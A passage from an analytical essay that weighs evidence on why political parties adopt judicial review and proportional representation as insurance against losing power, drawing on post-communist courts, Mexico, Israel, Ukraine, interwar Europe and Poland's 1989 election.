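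Laboratory experiments can separate the two, and their results are mixed. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, an experiment by Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues, people chose voting rules knowing how gains and losses would be distributed but not what their own would be. On average they adjusted the rule sensibly to lopsided distributions. *When more uncertainty leads to insufficient redistribution* reports that people who knew nothing about their future productivity chose less redistribution than theory predicts, while people with partial knowledge chose too much. Voigt (2015), in *Veilonomics*, surveys the theory, experiments and field evidence on both veils and judges their central conjectures unsatisfactory.

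### Przeworski on known and unknown strength

Przeworski's three cases of known and unknown strength rest on the same kind of reasoning. Institutions affect who wins later, so a party that knows it is strong wants rules that magnify its strength, such as a powerful presidency. A party that does not know whether it is strong or weak fears that those rules might magnify its rival's strength instead. If no party knows its own strength, they can all accept checks that make losing bearable.

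The premise that drafters are unsure of their strength is fairly safe. The case studies in Imbeau and Jacob's *Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2015) generally find considerable uncertainty in constitutional negotiations. But uncertainty is not always shared equally. Corrales points out that small opposition groups have little bargaining power even when the rules for choosing negotiators are favourable. Two large parties, each unsure of beating the other, may know that a third will stay small, so they have no need to insure themselves against ending up in its position.

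Przeworski also assumes that ignorance makes parties cautious. In the bargaining example, this is true of risk-averse parties, but it is true of risk-neutral ones only if conflict is destructive. Civil war is destructive enough to make caution sensible for almost anyone, so the assumption is more convincing for a regime near collapse than for an ordinary constitutional reform.

The claim that a party known to be strong gets the rules it wants has some support. Frye (1997), in *A Politics of Institutional Choice*, attributes differences in presidential power across 24 post-communist countries to the bargaining power of the electoral favourite and the uncertainty of the election. To get the rules it wants, a favourite therefore needs bargaining power as well as confidence that it will win. Jung and Deering (2015), in *Constitutional choices*, propose a related pattern, in which high uncertainty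 favours parliamentary government and low uncertainty favours presidential government.

The weakest premise is that it is dangerous for both sides to know they are equally matched. In the bargaining example, the range of acceptable deals is widest when both sides know the odds are even. Equality could still lead to war if the parties cannot divide the prize, as with a single powerful presidency, or if each holds out for the deal that favours it most. Corrales expects near-equality to favour restraint, but adds that two strong sides may decide they have no need to talk, so both need leaders willing to compromise.

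Equal strength and uncertainty are hard to separate in the evidence, because evenly matched parties usually face unpredictable elections. *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty* compares the most recent constitutions of 140 countries, all adopted between 1945 and 2018, and finds that those that took longer to draft tend to contain more guarantees of judicial independence. The study treats slow drafting as a sign of uncertainty, but two parties that knew they were equally strong might take just as long to agree, and the weaker of two unequal parties might prolong the talks to win concessions.

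A different problem with Przeworski's claim that ignorance produces the most stable constitutions is that the first election reveals much of what the parties did not know. Suppose that A and B agree on an even split when each seems equally likely to win, and the election then shows that A has an 80 percent chance of winning future contests. A would now want at least 64 instead of 50. The even split will last only if A cannot easily reopen the bargain, or if A would lose more than the extra 14 by breaking it.

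## Judicial review and the evidence that uncertain drafters want stronger courts

If uncertainty makes parties accept limits on power, evenly matched parties should write stronger courts into their constitutions than a dominant party would. Ginsburg tested this prediction in 2002 on eighteen post-communist countries. Nearly every country in the former Soviet bloc had created a constitutional court within a few years of the end of communist rule, usually on the German model, but their party systems differed widely.

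### Eighteen post-communist courts

Ginsburg measured uncertainty by the gap in seat share between the largest and second-largest parties in parliament. He reasoned that the smaller the gap, the less certain the largest party could have been of governing. The gap was 3 percentage points in Belarus and 59 in Romania.

He then looked at three features of a court that politicians in opposition ought to want. A larger court should make fewer mistakes, because more judges deliberate over each case. Longer terms should make judges harder to influence, because they don't need reappointment as soon. The third feature was access, meaning whether citizens could petition the court or ordinary judges could refer questions to it. Ginsburg fitted a straight line relating each feature to the seat lead, and another for an index combining all three.

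| Feature of the court | Change for each extra ten points of lead | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 1 fewer | −2.30 |
| Length of term | 0.3 years shorter | −1.22 |
| Open access | 7 percentage points less likely | −1.03 |
| Combined index | 0.65 lower | −2.47 |

With eighteen cases, a slope is statistically significant by the usual standard if its t-statistic is beyond about 2.1 in either direction. Only the slopes for court size and the index are significant, but all four are negative, as the insurance theory predicts.

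The article's results table lists the slope for court size as −.10, which looks negligible beside the −3.05 for term length. Recalculating it from the article's country data gives about −10.2, with a constant of 13.80. The two figures agree if the largest party's seat lead over the second is measured in percentage points for the first figure and as a fraction of all seats for the second. Either way, the predicted court size falls from about fourteen judges when the top two parties are level to about nine when the largest leads by 50 points.

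These results are fragile. Removing any one of the Czech Republic, Russia or Moldova from the same data leaves the court-size result short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Court size also accounts for nearly half of the combined index's slope, so the two significant results are hardly independent.

The term-length result depends on how many years a life appointment is counted as. Armenia, Estonia and Russia appointed judges for life, and Ginsburg counted this as eleven years, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Counting a life term as twenty years shrinks the slope by three-quarters, and counting it as twenty-five makes the slope positive. The largest party led by an average of 21 points in the twelve countries with open access to the courts and 30 points in the six with restricted access. This difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few countries it could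 easily be due to chance.

It is also doubtful that a larger court is a stronger one. The United States Supreme Court and France's Constitutional Council both have nine members, but for its first sixteen years the Council heard cases only from a few high officials. Mexico's 1994 reform cut its Supreme Court from 26 justices to 11 and replaced life tenure with fifteen-year terms. The court would therefore be weaker on two of Ginsburg's three measures, even though the reform gave the justices the power to annul laws for the first time.

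The seat lead is the only explanatory factor in each calculation, so it may reflect some other cause. Ginsburg observes that communist parties that stayed intact and wrote new constitutions quickly, as in Bulgaria and Romania, limited access to the court, and he attributes this to their confidence. But a party that has just run a dictatorship may dislike independent judges whatever its electoral prospects.

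### What the drafters expected

The theory concerns what politicians expected while they were drafting, but Ginsburg often had to infer this from the first election held afterwards, because the previous parliament had belonged to a one-party state. The result may be very different from what the parties foresaw. Poland's communists, for example, badly misjudged their prospects in 1989. Ginsburg's entry for Poland also uses the constitution of 1997, which was adopted fifteen years after the generals created the court.

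Aylin Aydin-Cakir criticises the use of seat shares more generally in *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty*, which compares Egypt's constitution of 2012 with Tunisia's of 2014. In Egypt, the Muslim Brotherhood's party held 42 percent of the seats and its nearest rival held 21 percent. In Tunisia, the Islamist party Ennahda held 41 percent and its nearest rival held 13 percent. Because Ennahda's lead was larger, Ginsburg's measure predicts weaker judicial protection in Tunisia. However, Tunisia's constitution protected judges considerably better than Egypt's did.

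Aydin-Cakir attributes the difference to public involvement. Egypt's drafters finished in eight months with little consultation, while Tunisia's took twenty-four, held 44 public meetings and faced pressure from a powerful trade union federation. Another explanation is closer to the insurance theory. In July 2013, while Ennahda was still drafting, a coup in Egypt overthrew the Muslim Brotherhood's government. Even if Ennahda's chance of losing the next election had not changed much, it could now see that losing power might be far worse than a term in opposition. It lost that election in October 2014, by 69 seats to 85.

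Aydin-Cakir tested the argument more widely by counting how many of six guarantees for judges, such as protected salaries and limits on dismissal, appeared in each of 140 constitutions. For a typical constitution that the executive drafted and voters approved, the estimated chance of having five of the six rises from 24 percent after one month of drafting to almost 60 percent after five years. These estimates control for ethnic diversity, the age of the regime and the level of democracy.

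It is less clear that this supports the insurance theory. Aydin-Cakir treats the length of drafting as a sign of uncertainty, but argues that long public deliberation builds trust between rivals and so *reduces* their uncertainty about what the winner will do. If so, parties adopt strong guarantees because they have become more confident that the next government will respect them. The insurance theory also assumes this confidence, since parties have no reason to seek protection that the winner will ignore. But it assumes too that they are unsure of winning, and the length of drafting is weak evidence of that.

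### Studies across many countries

In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014) conduct the broadest test of adoption, covering 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They control for lasting differences between countries and test whether adoption in one country makes it more likely in others. They find substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of judicial review, and no general evidence that federalism, ideas or international norms do.

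This is much stronger evidence than eighteen courts could provide, but it has the same timing problem. When a country had no seat shares from before its first constitution, Ginsburg and Versteeg used later ones, assuming that the drafters had foreseen them. Aydin-Cakir objects that one cannot infer from an election result what politicians were calculating beforehand. The objection matters most for new states and collapsing regimes, where forecasts are least reliable.

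A second limitation is that many countries with judicial review have no competitive elections. In a later handbook chapter, Ginsburg and Versteeg report that nearly three-quarters of constitutions in force provide for judicial review, including those of many non-democracies. Electoral insurance can't easily explain those courts. Davis, in a study printed in 2025, extends the theory to them by estimating each ruler's risk of losing office each year, with or without an election, and relating that risk to the independence of the courts.

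*Explaining Constitutional Change* examines how well constitutions protected judicial independence in up to 100 countries between 1950 and 2005. It finds only weak evidence for the insurance theory, but strong evidence that individual leaders' characteristics mattered. This conflicts less with Ginsburg and Versteeg than it seems to, because their study measures whether a constitution lets judges review laws, while this one measures how well it protects the judges. A constitution can give the power of review to judges whom the government can easily dismiss. But a party seeking insurance should want both review and protection, so the theory should hold on both measures.

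In a study published in the *Journal of Law and Courts* in April 2025, Epperly and Zeng examine how independent judges are in practice, using more than 2,200 annual observations from 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006. Their measure of independence combines eight earlier indicators. They compare it with their demand score, which rises with political competition and with the share of former leaders punished. That share was above zero in 43 percent of the observations, and it averaged about a third in those cases.

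Greater demand is associated with greater judicial independence, even after Epperly and Zeng control for national income, the age of the democracy and lasting differences between countries. But weak courts may also make it easier to punish former leaders, in which case independence also affects demand. To isolate the effect of demand, they use influences on it that should not affect the courts directly. Oil revenue lets a government spend without raising taxes, which helps it stay in office. The punishment of leaders in neighbouring countries may make a politician more afraid of losing. They combine the two into one instrument by multiplying oil production by one plus the neighbours' rate of punishment. In a further test, they add a second instrument that uses foreign aid in place of oil.

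The estimated effect is large. Moving from the bottom quarter of demand to the top quarter, from 0.37 to 0.57, is associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in judicial independence. Epperly and Zeng compare this to the change in several Latin American judiciaries over their countries' whole experience of democracy.

There are several reasons for caution. Oil could affect courts directly, since a government funded by oil has less need to reassure taxpayers and investors. Aid could too, since donors sometimes pay for judicial reform. The two parts of each instrument should also have opposite effects. More oil should reduce the demand for insurance and more punishment in neighboring countries should increase it, yet both make the product larger. The first instrument multiplies oil production, which varies enormously, by one plus a share, which can only vary between one and two, so it probably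 reflects oil much more than fear. The two instruments narrowly passed the standard consistency test (p = 0.08), but that test cannot detect a flaw they share.

The competition measure raises a different difficulty because it is high when opposition parties control many seats in the legislature. A government in that position may want independent judges, as the insurance theory holds, or it may want obedient ones and lack the votes to get them. Either would produce the same correlation between competition and judicial independence. Boston and colleagues develop a related alternative in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, where competition can leave a legislature too ineffective to make policy or restrain judges, so judges step in and become independent without any politician intending it. Insurance, by contrast, requires somebody to pass a law, amend a constitution or refrain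 from an attack on the courts that would have succeeded. If courts are independent only because the legislature is deadlocked, they should lose that independence once a government has a working majority, even if it expects to lose the next election.

Epperly argues in *(Re)examining the insurance model of judicial independence across democracies* that results also depend on which countries count as democracies. This is awkward for a theory of transitions, because countries near the boundary between democracy and dictatorship are often in transition. In *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law*, Petersen and Chatziathanasiou (2022) review selected studies in the wider field and conclude that many have weak methods for separating causes from correlations. Evidence from a single country can't settle the general question, but it can show what politicians asked for and feared.

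### Mexico

Mexico provides the most detailed evidence of a ruling party strengthening a court as its position weakened. Finkel argues in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* that President Zedillo designed the powers the Supreme Court gained in 1994 to protect his Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) where it felt most vulnerable. The court could now annul unconstitutional laws at the request of a third of the legislature that had passed them, and it could settle disputes between federal, state and city governments.

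The details suggest that the PRI wanted protection in case it lost power, but wanted to give up little power in return. The court could annul a law only if eight of its eleven justices agreed. Legislators had to challenge a law within thirty days of its publication, so they could not contest any law from the PRI's decades in power, but a PRI minority in a future legislature could still contest new laws. Until 1996 the court also could not review electoral laws, which favoured the PRI.

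Even so, the court ruled against the PRI while the party still held the presidency. In 1998 the justices unanimously struck down an electoral law in the state of Quintana Roo that would have given the PRI a majority of seats with less than 40 percent of the vote. In August 2000 they ordered Zedillo to give Congress secret banking records for an investigation into the financing of PRI campaigns, including his own, and his government complied.

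The PRI had another motive besides insurance, because it could not amend the constitution without votes from the opposition National Action Party (PAN). The PAN demanded a stronger judiciary than Zedillo had first proposed, so the court gained some of its power in exchange for PAN votes. Finkel accepts this and attributes the final design to both pressures. Zedillo's original proposal is better evidence of what the PRI itself wanted, and it would already have strengthened the court.

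Mexico's states allow a more systematic test because they created administrative courts, which hear complaints against officials, at different times and under different party balances. Bertoli, Garcia and Garoupa (2022), in *Testing an application of the political insurance model*, studied the 32 courts created between 1974 and 2017. Their findings fit better with a government protecting itself against disloyal officials. They do not fit the usual version of the theory, in which a party protects itself against losing power.

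*Judicial Politics of the Mexican Subnational Administrative Courts* (García García 2016), an earlier dissertation by one of the three, makes the reason easier to see. The arrival of a governor from a different party than the last one raised the estimated chance of a state adding a court to its constitution during a three-year legislature by 49 percentage points, and the chance of it actually setting one up by 29. The largest party's seat lead had no detectable effect on whether a state created a court. The new governors all came from outside the PRI and took over a civil service that the PRI had staffed. A court that heard citizens' complaints would help these governors discover which officials were ignoring instructions.

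This counts against a general claim that insecure politicians create courts of every kind. It counts less against Ginsburg's theory, because administrative courts cannot strike down legislation and so offer a defeated party little protection from a new majority. Court budgets are a closer test, since courts can do little without money. In *Elections, Ideology, or Opposition?*, Ingram studied judicial spending in 31 Mexican states from 1993 to 2009. Some competition was necessary for new parties to emerge, but further competition had mixed effects. Ideology had a clearer influence, and parties of the left in particular spent more on courts.

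### Judges who are expected to stay friendly

Ran Hirschl, a political scientist, developed the theory of hegemonic preservation from what he called constitutional revolutions in Canada, New Zealand, Israel and South Africa. In each, he argued, an established elite was losing its hold on elected politics but still had close ties to the senior judiciary. In his account, the elite gave up very little by moving disputed questions to the courts, because it expected judges with similar values to decide them much as it would have. The theory also explains why groups sometimes strengthen courts while they are still comfortably in control, which is hard to explain with the insurance theory.

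The two theories can be hard to tell apart, as in Israel. A secular elite of European Jewish origin dominated politics until the late 1970s, when power began to alternate between the Labor and Likud parties. In 1992 secular politicians passed two Basic Laws that protected civil rights and let the Supreme Court annul legislation. Ginsburg, who cites Hirschl's work on the case, interprets the laws as insurance because these politicians faced a rising ultra-Orthodox party and a huge wave of immigration from the former Soviet Union. But Ginsburg also writes that judicial review would protect the secular elite's values from future attack, which is close to Hirschl's view.

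Ginsburg's inequality can accommodate Hirschl's argument, because it implies that drafters find judicial review more attractive when they think the judges are loyal to them. But a theory that fits both neutral and friendly courts is hard to refute, so it helps to ask where Ginsburg's and Hirschl's predictions would differ.

Rules for appointing judges are the best evidence for telling the two theories apart. A party that wants insurance because it expects to lose cannot count on choosing future judges, so it should favour a method that requires rival parties to agree, such as a two-thirds vote. An elite trying to preserve its influence should prefer a method that its opponents cannot affect, such as letting sitting judges choose their successors. Once the friendly judges have retired, an elite that wanted allies should lose interest in the court, while a party that wanted insurance should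 keep supporting it as long as the judges restrain whoever governs.

Mexico's evidence on this is mixed. The 1994 reform replaced every member of the Supreme Court and required two-thirds of the Senate to confirm each new justice. The PRI held 74 percent of the Senate at the time, so it could have confirmed the first eleven without opposition votes, as Hirschl would expect, even though the rule looks designed to select neutral judges. If the party meant to appoint allies, it failed, since those justices soon ruled against it unanimously. The rule makes more sense as insurance for a later period, when the PRI might have too few senators to choose judges but enough to block them.

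Dramanda compared the two theories for Indonesia's Constitutional Court and found that hegemonic preservation was insufficient and that insurance explained the court better. Indonesia is a fairly easy case for insurance, however, because its drafters had just seen a president removed from office and wanted a court to judge any future attempt to remove one. Hirschl's theory would be more likely to hold in countries with a long-established elite and judges from the same background.

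### Imitation and pressure from Europe

Constitution drafters often work in a hurry, and copying a respected court is quicker than inventing one. After 1989, Eastern European drafters also wanted Western governments to accept their countries as democracies, and a constitutional court was a visible sign of democracy. If most of them adopted courts for this reason, party strength might explain some details of the courts but not why they existed.

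The pattern of adoption partly supports this. Ginsburg counted 66 systems of judicial review created or revived since 1980, 47 of which gave the task to a special body. A survey of the world's constitutions in 1978 had found such courts in only 26 percent. Drafters also copied particular rules. Bulgaria, South Korea and Mongolia adopted Italy's practice of dividing appointments equally among three branches of the state. *Diffusion and the Constitutionalization of Europe* calls the evidence for constitutional diffusion overwhelming at first sight and argues that any theory of constitutional design must address it.

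Pressure from the European Union is a weaker explanation than imitation. The EU set out its political conditions for new members in June 1993, but at least nine of the eighteen constitutions in Ginsburg's table date from 1992 or earlier. The EU also could not easily have insisted on a special constitutional court, since only five of its fifteen members had one when Ginsburg was writing. Mongolia created one with no prospect of membership. Drafters elsewhere may still have anticipated what European governments would like. The prospect of membership may also have discouraged later attacks on courts, but that would help to explain why courts survived more than why drafters adopted them.

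*Constitutional Borrowing and Nonborrowing* argues that looking only at the rules drafters copied can exaggerate the role of imitation. It treats drafters as choosing among several foreign models or rejecting them all. The balance of party strength is a plausible explanation for their choice. The German model was equally available in Sofia and Budapest, but Hungary let anyone petition its court, while Bulgaria allowed only official bodies and groups of legislators to do so.

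If imitation is the main cause, a court's design should follow that of neighbouring countries or foreign advisers, whatever the balance between the parties. If insurance is the main cause, drafters using the same model should alter it to suit their own prospects, for instance by restricting access to the court when they expect to win. Ginsburg's results on the eighteen courts weakly favour insurance. Ginsburg and Versteeg's much larger study found no general effect of international diffusion, and Mexican states were less likely to add an administrative court to their constitutions when more of their neighbours had done so. García García wonders whether the neighbours' experience put them off but has no evidence that it did. Imitation probably explains much of the similarity among Eastern Europe's courts, while competition explains some of the differences.

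### Incumbents who want obedient judges

The most serious challenge to the insurance theory comes from the political scientist Maria Popova, who argues that in some regimes competition makes courts less independent. Popova (2012) compared Russia and Ukraine using about 1,000 lower-court decisions from 1998 to 2004. Politics was becoming more competitive in Ukraine and less competitive in Russia, so the insurance theory would predict more independent courts in Ukraine. Politicians interfered with justice in both countries, but Popova found that those in power put more pressure on the courts in Ukraine.

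*Judges and Politicians*, a chapter of the same book, limits the claim to regimes that are neither consolidated democracies nor consolidated dictatorships. Weak incumbents in these regimes need obedient courts more than strong incumbents do, because judges can help them stay in power. *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies* adds that competition also makes the outcome of more cases matter to the government. Few lawsuits threaten a dominant party, but in a close race a dispute over a candidate's registration, a newspaper's licence or a vote count may decide who governs.

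A governing party should prefer an obedient court to insurance if the court would reduce its risk enough. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the party has a 40 percent chance of losing 50. An independent court that always prevented this loss would be worth 20, or 10 after subtracting a premium of 10. If obedient judges could disqualify a rival and reduce the chance of the loss to 10 percent, the party's expected harm would fall from 20 to 5. The party would gain 15 and pay no premium, so it should prefer the obedient court. If obedient judges could reduce the chance only to 30 percent, they would be worth just 5, and insurance would be the better choice.

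Both theories could therefore be right about different countries, depending on how much judges can affect who wins elections. In an established democracy they usually can't do much, because election officials, journalists and voters would resist. In an unconsolidated regime they may be able to decide the result. This difference might also help to explain why Epperly's results change with the definition of democracy.

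Ukraine also illustrates the difference between a court's design and its independence. Ukraine has the largest court of the eighteen countries in Ginsburg's table, with nineteen judges and open access, and its largest party led by only 19 points. This design fits the insurance theory well. But *Crize instituţionale* describes Ukraine as having both fragmented political power and dependent courts, the opposite of what theories of electoral competition predict. The decisions Popova studied came from lower courts, while Ginsburg's data concern the constitutional court, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Drafters may have wanted protection in 1996, while governments a few years later may have wanted to win particular cases.

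*Politicians' Capacity to Pressure the Courts* acknowledges that theories stressing legal safeguards also predict more independent judges in Russia, because the Russian judiciary had better structural protection. Ukrainian politicians may have interfered more only because it was easier for them. Popova devotes that chapter to qualitative evidence on the question, but a comparison of two countries cannot fully separate opportunity from motive.

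A better test would follow one country over time while the legal protection of its judges stayed the same. As the government's defeat becomes more likely, interference should increase if Popova is right, especially in cases that could affect the next election, and decrease if the insurance theory is right. Ideally the test would also separate election cases from the rest, because a worried government might press judges to keep its rivals off the ballot while strengthening the laws that would protect its own members after a defeat.

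Recent evidence from Türkiye concerns the opposite situation, a government that had little reason to fear defeat. By 2010 the ruling party had won two general elections by wide margins, and it then held a referendum on restructuring the judiciary. Garoupa and Spruk (2025), in *Populist constitutional backsliding and judicial independence*, estimate what would have happened without the referendum by combining data from other Mediterranean countries into an artificial Türkiye. In the real Türkiye, judicial independence fell sharply and stayed low through 2023, when the study period ended. The insurance theory predicts this behavior from a party confident of staying in power. The case also shows that strong incumbents, as well as weak ones, can want obedient courts, though Popova never claimed otherwise.

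Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, a paper for American state judges, reports that institutions in several established democracies have also tried recently to limit judicial independence after rulings they disliked. Courts have challenged these measures but have sometimes lost independence anyway. Stephenson's model of alternating parties allows for such attacks when one party stops expecting to lose elections or finds the court's rulings too damaging. The attacks would support the theory only if researchers could show that one of those changes came first.

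## Proportional representation as protection against losing

A court helps a defeated party only if the new government obeys the judges. Proportional representation protects the party earlier, when officials convert votes into seats. Once the party's members take their seats, the winner can't easily remove them.

### What a party can win and lose

In a 100-seat parliament with two parties, a perfectly proportional rule gives a party with 55 percent of the vote 55 seats. If each district instead elects the one candidate with the most votes, the larger party usually gets bonus seats, because it carries many districts by small margins. The cube rule, an old rule of thumb for British elections, estimates this bonus by setting the ratio of the parties' seats equal to the cube of the ratio of their votes.

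| Party's share of the vote | Seats under a proportional rule | Seats under a majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 77 |
| 55% | 55 | 65 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 45% | 45 | 35 |
| 40% | 40 | 23 |
| 25% | 25 | 4 |

A party whose vote falls from 55 to 45 percent loses 10 seats under the proportional rule and about 30 under the majority rule. The premium for this protection is the seat bonus that the party gives up if it wins. At 60 percent of the vote the bonus is 17 seats, the same number that proportional representation saves the party at 40 percent. A party that is more likely to win than lose should therefore want the proportional rule only if it is risk-averse. If it values seats at their square root, as in the earlier bargaining example, and expects either 60 or 40 percent of the vote, it should prefer proportional representation unless its chance of winning exceeds about 60 percent.

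The choice of electoral rule matters more when one side is divided. Suppose that in every district the socialists have 40 percent of the vote and the liberals and conservatives have 30 percent each. If the candidate with the most votes wins, the socialists take all 100 seats. Under a proportional rule, they take 40, and the other two parties can govern together with 60.

### The Rokkan-Boix thesis

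Something similar happened in Europe when working men gained the vote. Stein Rokkan, a Norwegian political scientist, argued in 1970 that workers' parties wanted proportional representation to get into parliament, while the most threatened older parties wanted it to stay there. Boix (1999), in *Setting the Rules of the Game*, points out that Rokkan's argument doesn't explain why Britain kept its majority system despite a growing Labour Party.

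Boix argues that the established parties switched only when the new party was strong and the old parties were so evenly matched that their voters could not tell which one to unite behind. If one old party was clearly ahead, it could expect to collect all the anti-socialist votes, so it had no reason to change the rule. Britain's Conservatives were in this position after the Liberals split during the First World War. By the 1930s the Conservatives had close to half the vote and the Liberals had little more than 6 percent.

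Labour's behaviour fits the insurance theory. Most Labour MPs favoured proportional representation until 1921, but by 1923–24, when the party had established its lead over the Liberals, an overwhelming majority opposed it.

Boix tested the argument on 22 countries that had democratic governments between the world wars. He measured each electoral system by its effective threshold, roughly the share of the vote that gives a party an even chance of a seat. It is 35 percent in single-member districts and under 1 percent in a district with 100 seats. He measured the threat to the old parties by multiplying the socialist vote by the effective number of non-socialist parties, a count that gives large parties more weight than small ones. The greater the threat, the lower the threshold tended to be. His estimates for a typical large country show how the two conditions work together:

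| Effective number of non-socialist parties | Threshold with a 10% socialist vote | Threshold with a 40% socialist vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 22% |
| 4 | 27% | 13% |
| 6 | 25% | 4% |

Germany is close to the bottom right corner. Before the First World War, its Social Democrats had about 34 percent of the vote and faced the equivalent of six other parties. The threshold in 1919 was below 2 percent.

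### Were the old parties really afraid?

Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007) reject this account in *Economic Interests and the Origins of Electoral Systems*. They point out that seven of the countries Boix studied, including Belgium, Germany and Norway, already held run-off elections. If no candidate won a majority in the first round, conservative and liberal voters could unite behind whichever of their candidates was ahead. A divided right could therefore stop the socialists without adopting proportional representation.

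Boix had anticipated the point. A run-off may save the right as a whole, but the party that comes third loses its seat. If two old parties are equally strong, each has an even chance of disappearing, and a slight aversion to risk would make both prefer a proportional rule. This argument is convincing if the same party trails everywhere. But if the liberals lead in the towns and the conservatives in the countryside, both survive, as Cusack and colleagues observe.

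Cusack and colleagues also reworked Boix's own example, in which the socialists stand at 0.35 on a left-right scale, the liberals at 0.65 and the conservatives at 0.85. Under majority voting, they reason, the conservatives would withdraw to avoid guaranteeing a socialist victory, and the liberals would then win half the time and govern alone. Under proportional representation, the socialists would still win half the time, but the rest of the time the liberals would have to share power with the conservatives at a compromise position of 0.75. On average, policy would be 0.15 from the liberals' ideal under majority voting and 0.20 under proportional representation, so the liberals would refuse to switch.

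This result assumes that parties care only about policy. Conservative politicians who cared about their own seats would be unlikely to withdraw so that a liberal could win. In Dixon and Ginsburg's terms, Cusack and colleagues show that the liberals didn't need proportional representation as policy insurance, while the parties in Boix's account want it as power insurance.

The statistical challenge is more serious. Cusack and colleagues dropped three countries that lacked suitable data from before the change of system, and corrected the election years for three others. The effect of threat was then not statistically significant, mainly because Sweden's socialist share was 15 percent in the earlier election they used and 44 percent in the one Boix had used. When they also replaced the number of non-socialist parties with a measure of the largest one's lead over the second largest, the effect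 almost vanished.

That last step is less persuasive than the correction of dates, because few politicians would have judged their safety by its measure of balance. The measure is 1/(lead + 1), with the lead in percentage points, so it falls by half when a lead grows from zero to one point but hardly changes when a lead grows from 20 points to 40.

Cusack and colleagues' own explanation is economic. They argue that where employers and unions had learned to cooperate over wages and training, right-wing parties wanted a parliament in which every organised group had a voice, and so accepted proportional representation even though it helped the left. Cusack and colleagues scored 18 countries from 0 to 5 on how well organised their economies had been around 1900, and this score alone accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in thresholds. But the eight countries that score 5 are all in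 continental Europe, and the six that score 0 are all English-speaking. Almost any other difference between those two groups, such as the British political inheritance shared by the English-speaking countries, would predict the electoral system nearly as well.

If Cusack and colleagues are correct, right-wing parties adopted proportional representation where they feared the left least, which is the opposite of what the insurance theory predicts. The evidence from a century ago is inconclusive. Labour's change of mind shows that parties judged electoral rules by their own prospects, but not that fear of losing drove the wave of reforms around 1919.

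Both accounts also assume that politicians could predict how a rule would affect them. Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman questioned this in *Strategic Fools?* (2005), arguing that parties often miscalculated when they chose electoral rules under extreme uncertainty. In *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?* (2002), Kaminski found that Polish parties gained little from their efforts to design favourable rules between 1989 and 1993. Kaminski reports that they supported the rule that turned out better for them about as often as one that turned out worse. The causes Kaminski lists include a lack of expertise, biased polls, sudden shifts in opinion, and new parties and coalitions that formed after the law had passed.

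### Poland's communists choose majority voting

In Poland in 1989, the communists asked for majority voting, although they were the party that needed proportional representation most. The round-table agreement guaranteed them and their allies 65 percent of the Sejm, left the other 161 seats to candidates from outside those parties, and created a freely elected Senate of 100 members. For the contested seats, the communists proposed a two-round majority system, in which a candidate needed more than half the votes to win in the first round.

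Solidarity won all 161 of the freely contested Sejm seats and 99 of the 100 Senate seats with a much smaller share of the vote. Hayden's *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland* puts that share at around 70 percent, against about 25 percent for the communists.

The communists had expected to do much better. Andrzej Werblan, a former member of the party's Politburo, told Hayden that party headquarters was counting on 50 to 60 percent of the vote and 64 Senate seats. The cube rule gives a party with 55 percent of the vote almost exactly that many seats. The party's actual support was close to the bottom row of the table, where majority voting is disastrous. Other leaders were less optimistic, some expecting only about a third of the vote, but the confident view prevailed.

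Some of this confidence came from bad polls. About 30 percent of people, many of them Solidarity supporters, refused to answer the state polling agency, and others didn't believe that their answers were secret. But even these polls should have worried the party. In January 1989 only 26 percent of respondents said that the party served society well, while 54 percent said that it didn't. Mieczysław Rakowski, then prime minister, recalled a May poll with the government side at 14 percent and Solidarity at 40 percent. He could not explain afterwards why the leadership had assumed that the undecided would vote for it. General Jaruzelski explained that "we were used to winning the election no matter what".

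Taagepera and Kaminski (2025), in *The Tailor of Marrakech*, argue that a lack of expert electoral advice at the round table helped Solidarity. Hayden's evidence suggests that party leaders had the advice and rejected it. Stanisław Gebethner, a constitutional scholar on the government side, proposed electing the Senate proportionally in 13 large constituencies. A senior party official told him that the idea was academically interesting but that the regional party secretaries were sure of winning under majority rule. Werblan wrote to Rakowski on 17 March recommending Poland's prewar proportional system, which he thought would give the party about 30 senators. Hayden conducted most of her interviews a decade later, when everyone had reason to claim foresight, but Werblan's letter, which Rakowski later published, was written at the time.

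The communists also misjudged the 35 seats reserved for a national list of prominent figures, who stood unopposed. Each candidate still needed more than half the votes, and voters could reject them by crossing out their names. Most of them, including Rakowski, lost, and the law provided no second round for these seats. Werblan recalled that Solidarity's leaders were embarrassed, because the defeat threatened the agreement. They still thought the agreement worth keeping, so they joined the communists in changing the electoral law between rounds to let the seats be filled. Without that change, the communists would not have received their guaranteed share.

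### What another rule would have changed

Kaminski (1999), in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, concludes that both sides would have accepted the single transferable vote and that it would have given the communists a much better result. Voters in this system rank the candidates in a district with several seats. Surplus votes for winning candidates and votes for eliminated candidates pass to the voters' next choices. Seats are usually close to proportional to votes, so with about a quarter of the vote, the communists could have expected roughly 25 senators instead of none.

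The proposal was realistic, because Estonia adopted the same system, the single transferable vote, the following year. According to Taagepera and Kaminski, the opposition Popular Front wanted party lists, while the communists feared that even their popular candidates would lose under the party's discredited label. The single transferable vote let people vote for individuals and still gave each side a roughly proportional share of seats. It might have solved a similar problem in Poland, where Kaminski and others think the communists avoided party lists partly because lists would have meant recognising Solidarity as a rival party.

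It is less certain that 25 senators would have saved the regime. Solidarity would still have controlled the Senate, and the communists would still have depended on their allies for a majority in the Sejm. The argument for Kaminski's conclusion therefore depends on morale. Jaruzelski called the result a "psychological knockout" and thought 70 Solidarity senators would have had a very different effect from 99. A less humiliating defeat might have kept the allied parties loyal that summer, but nobody can test this.

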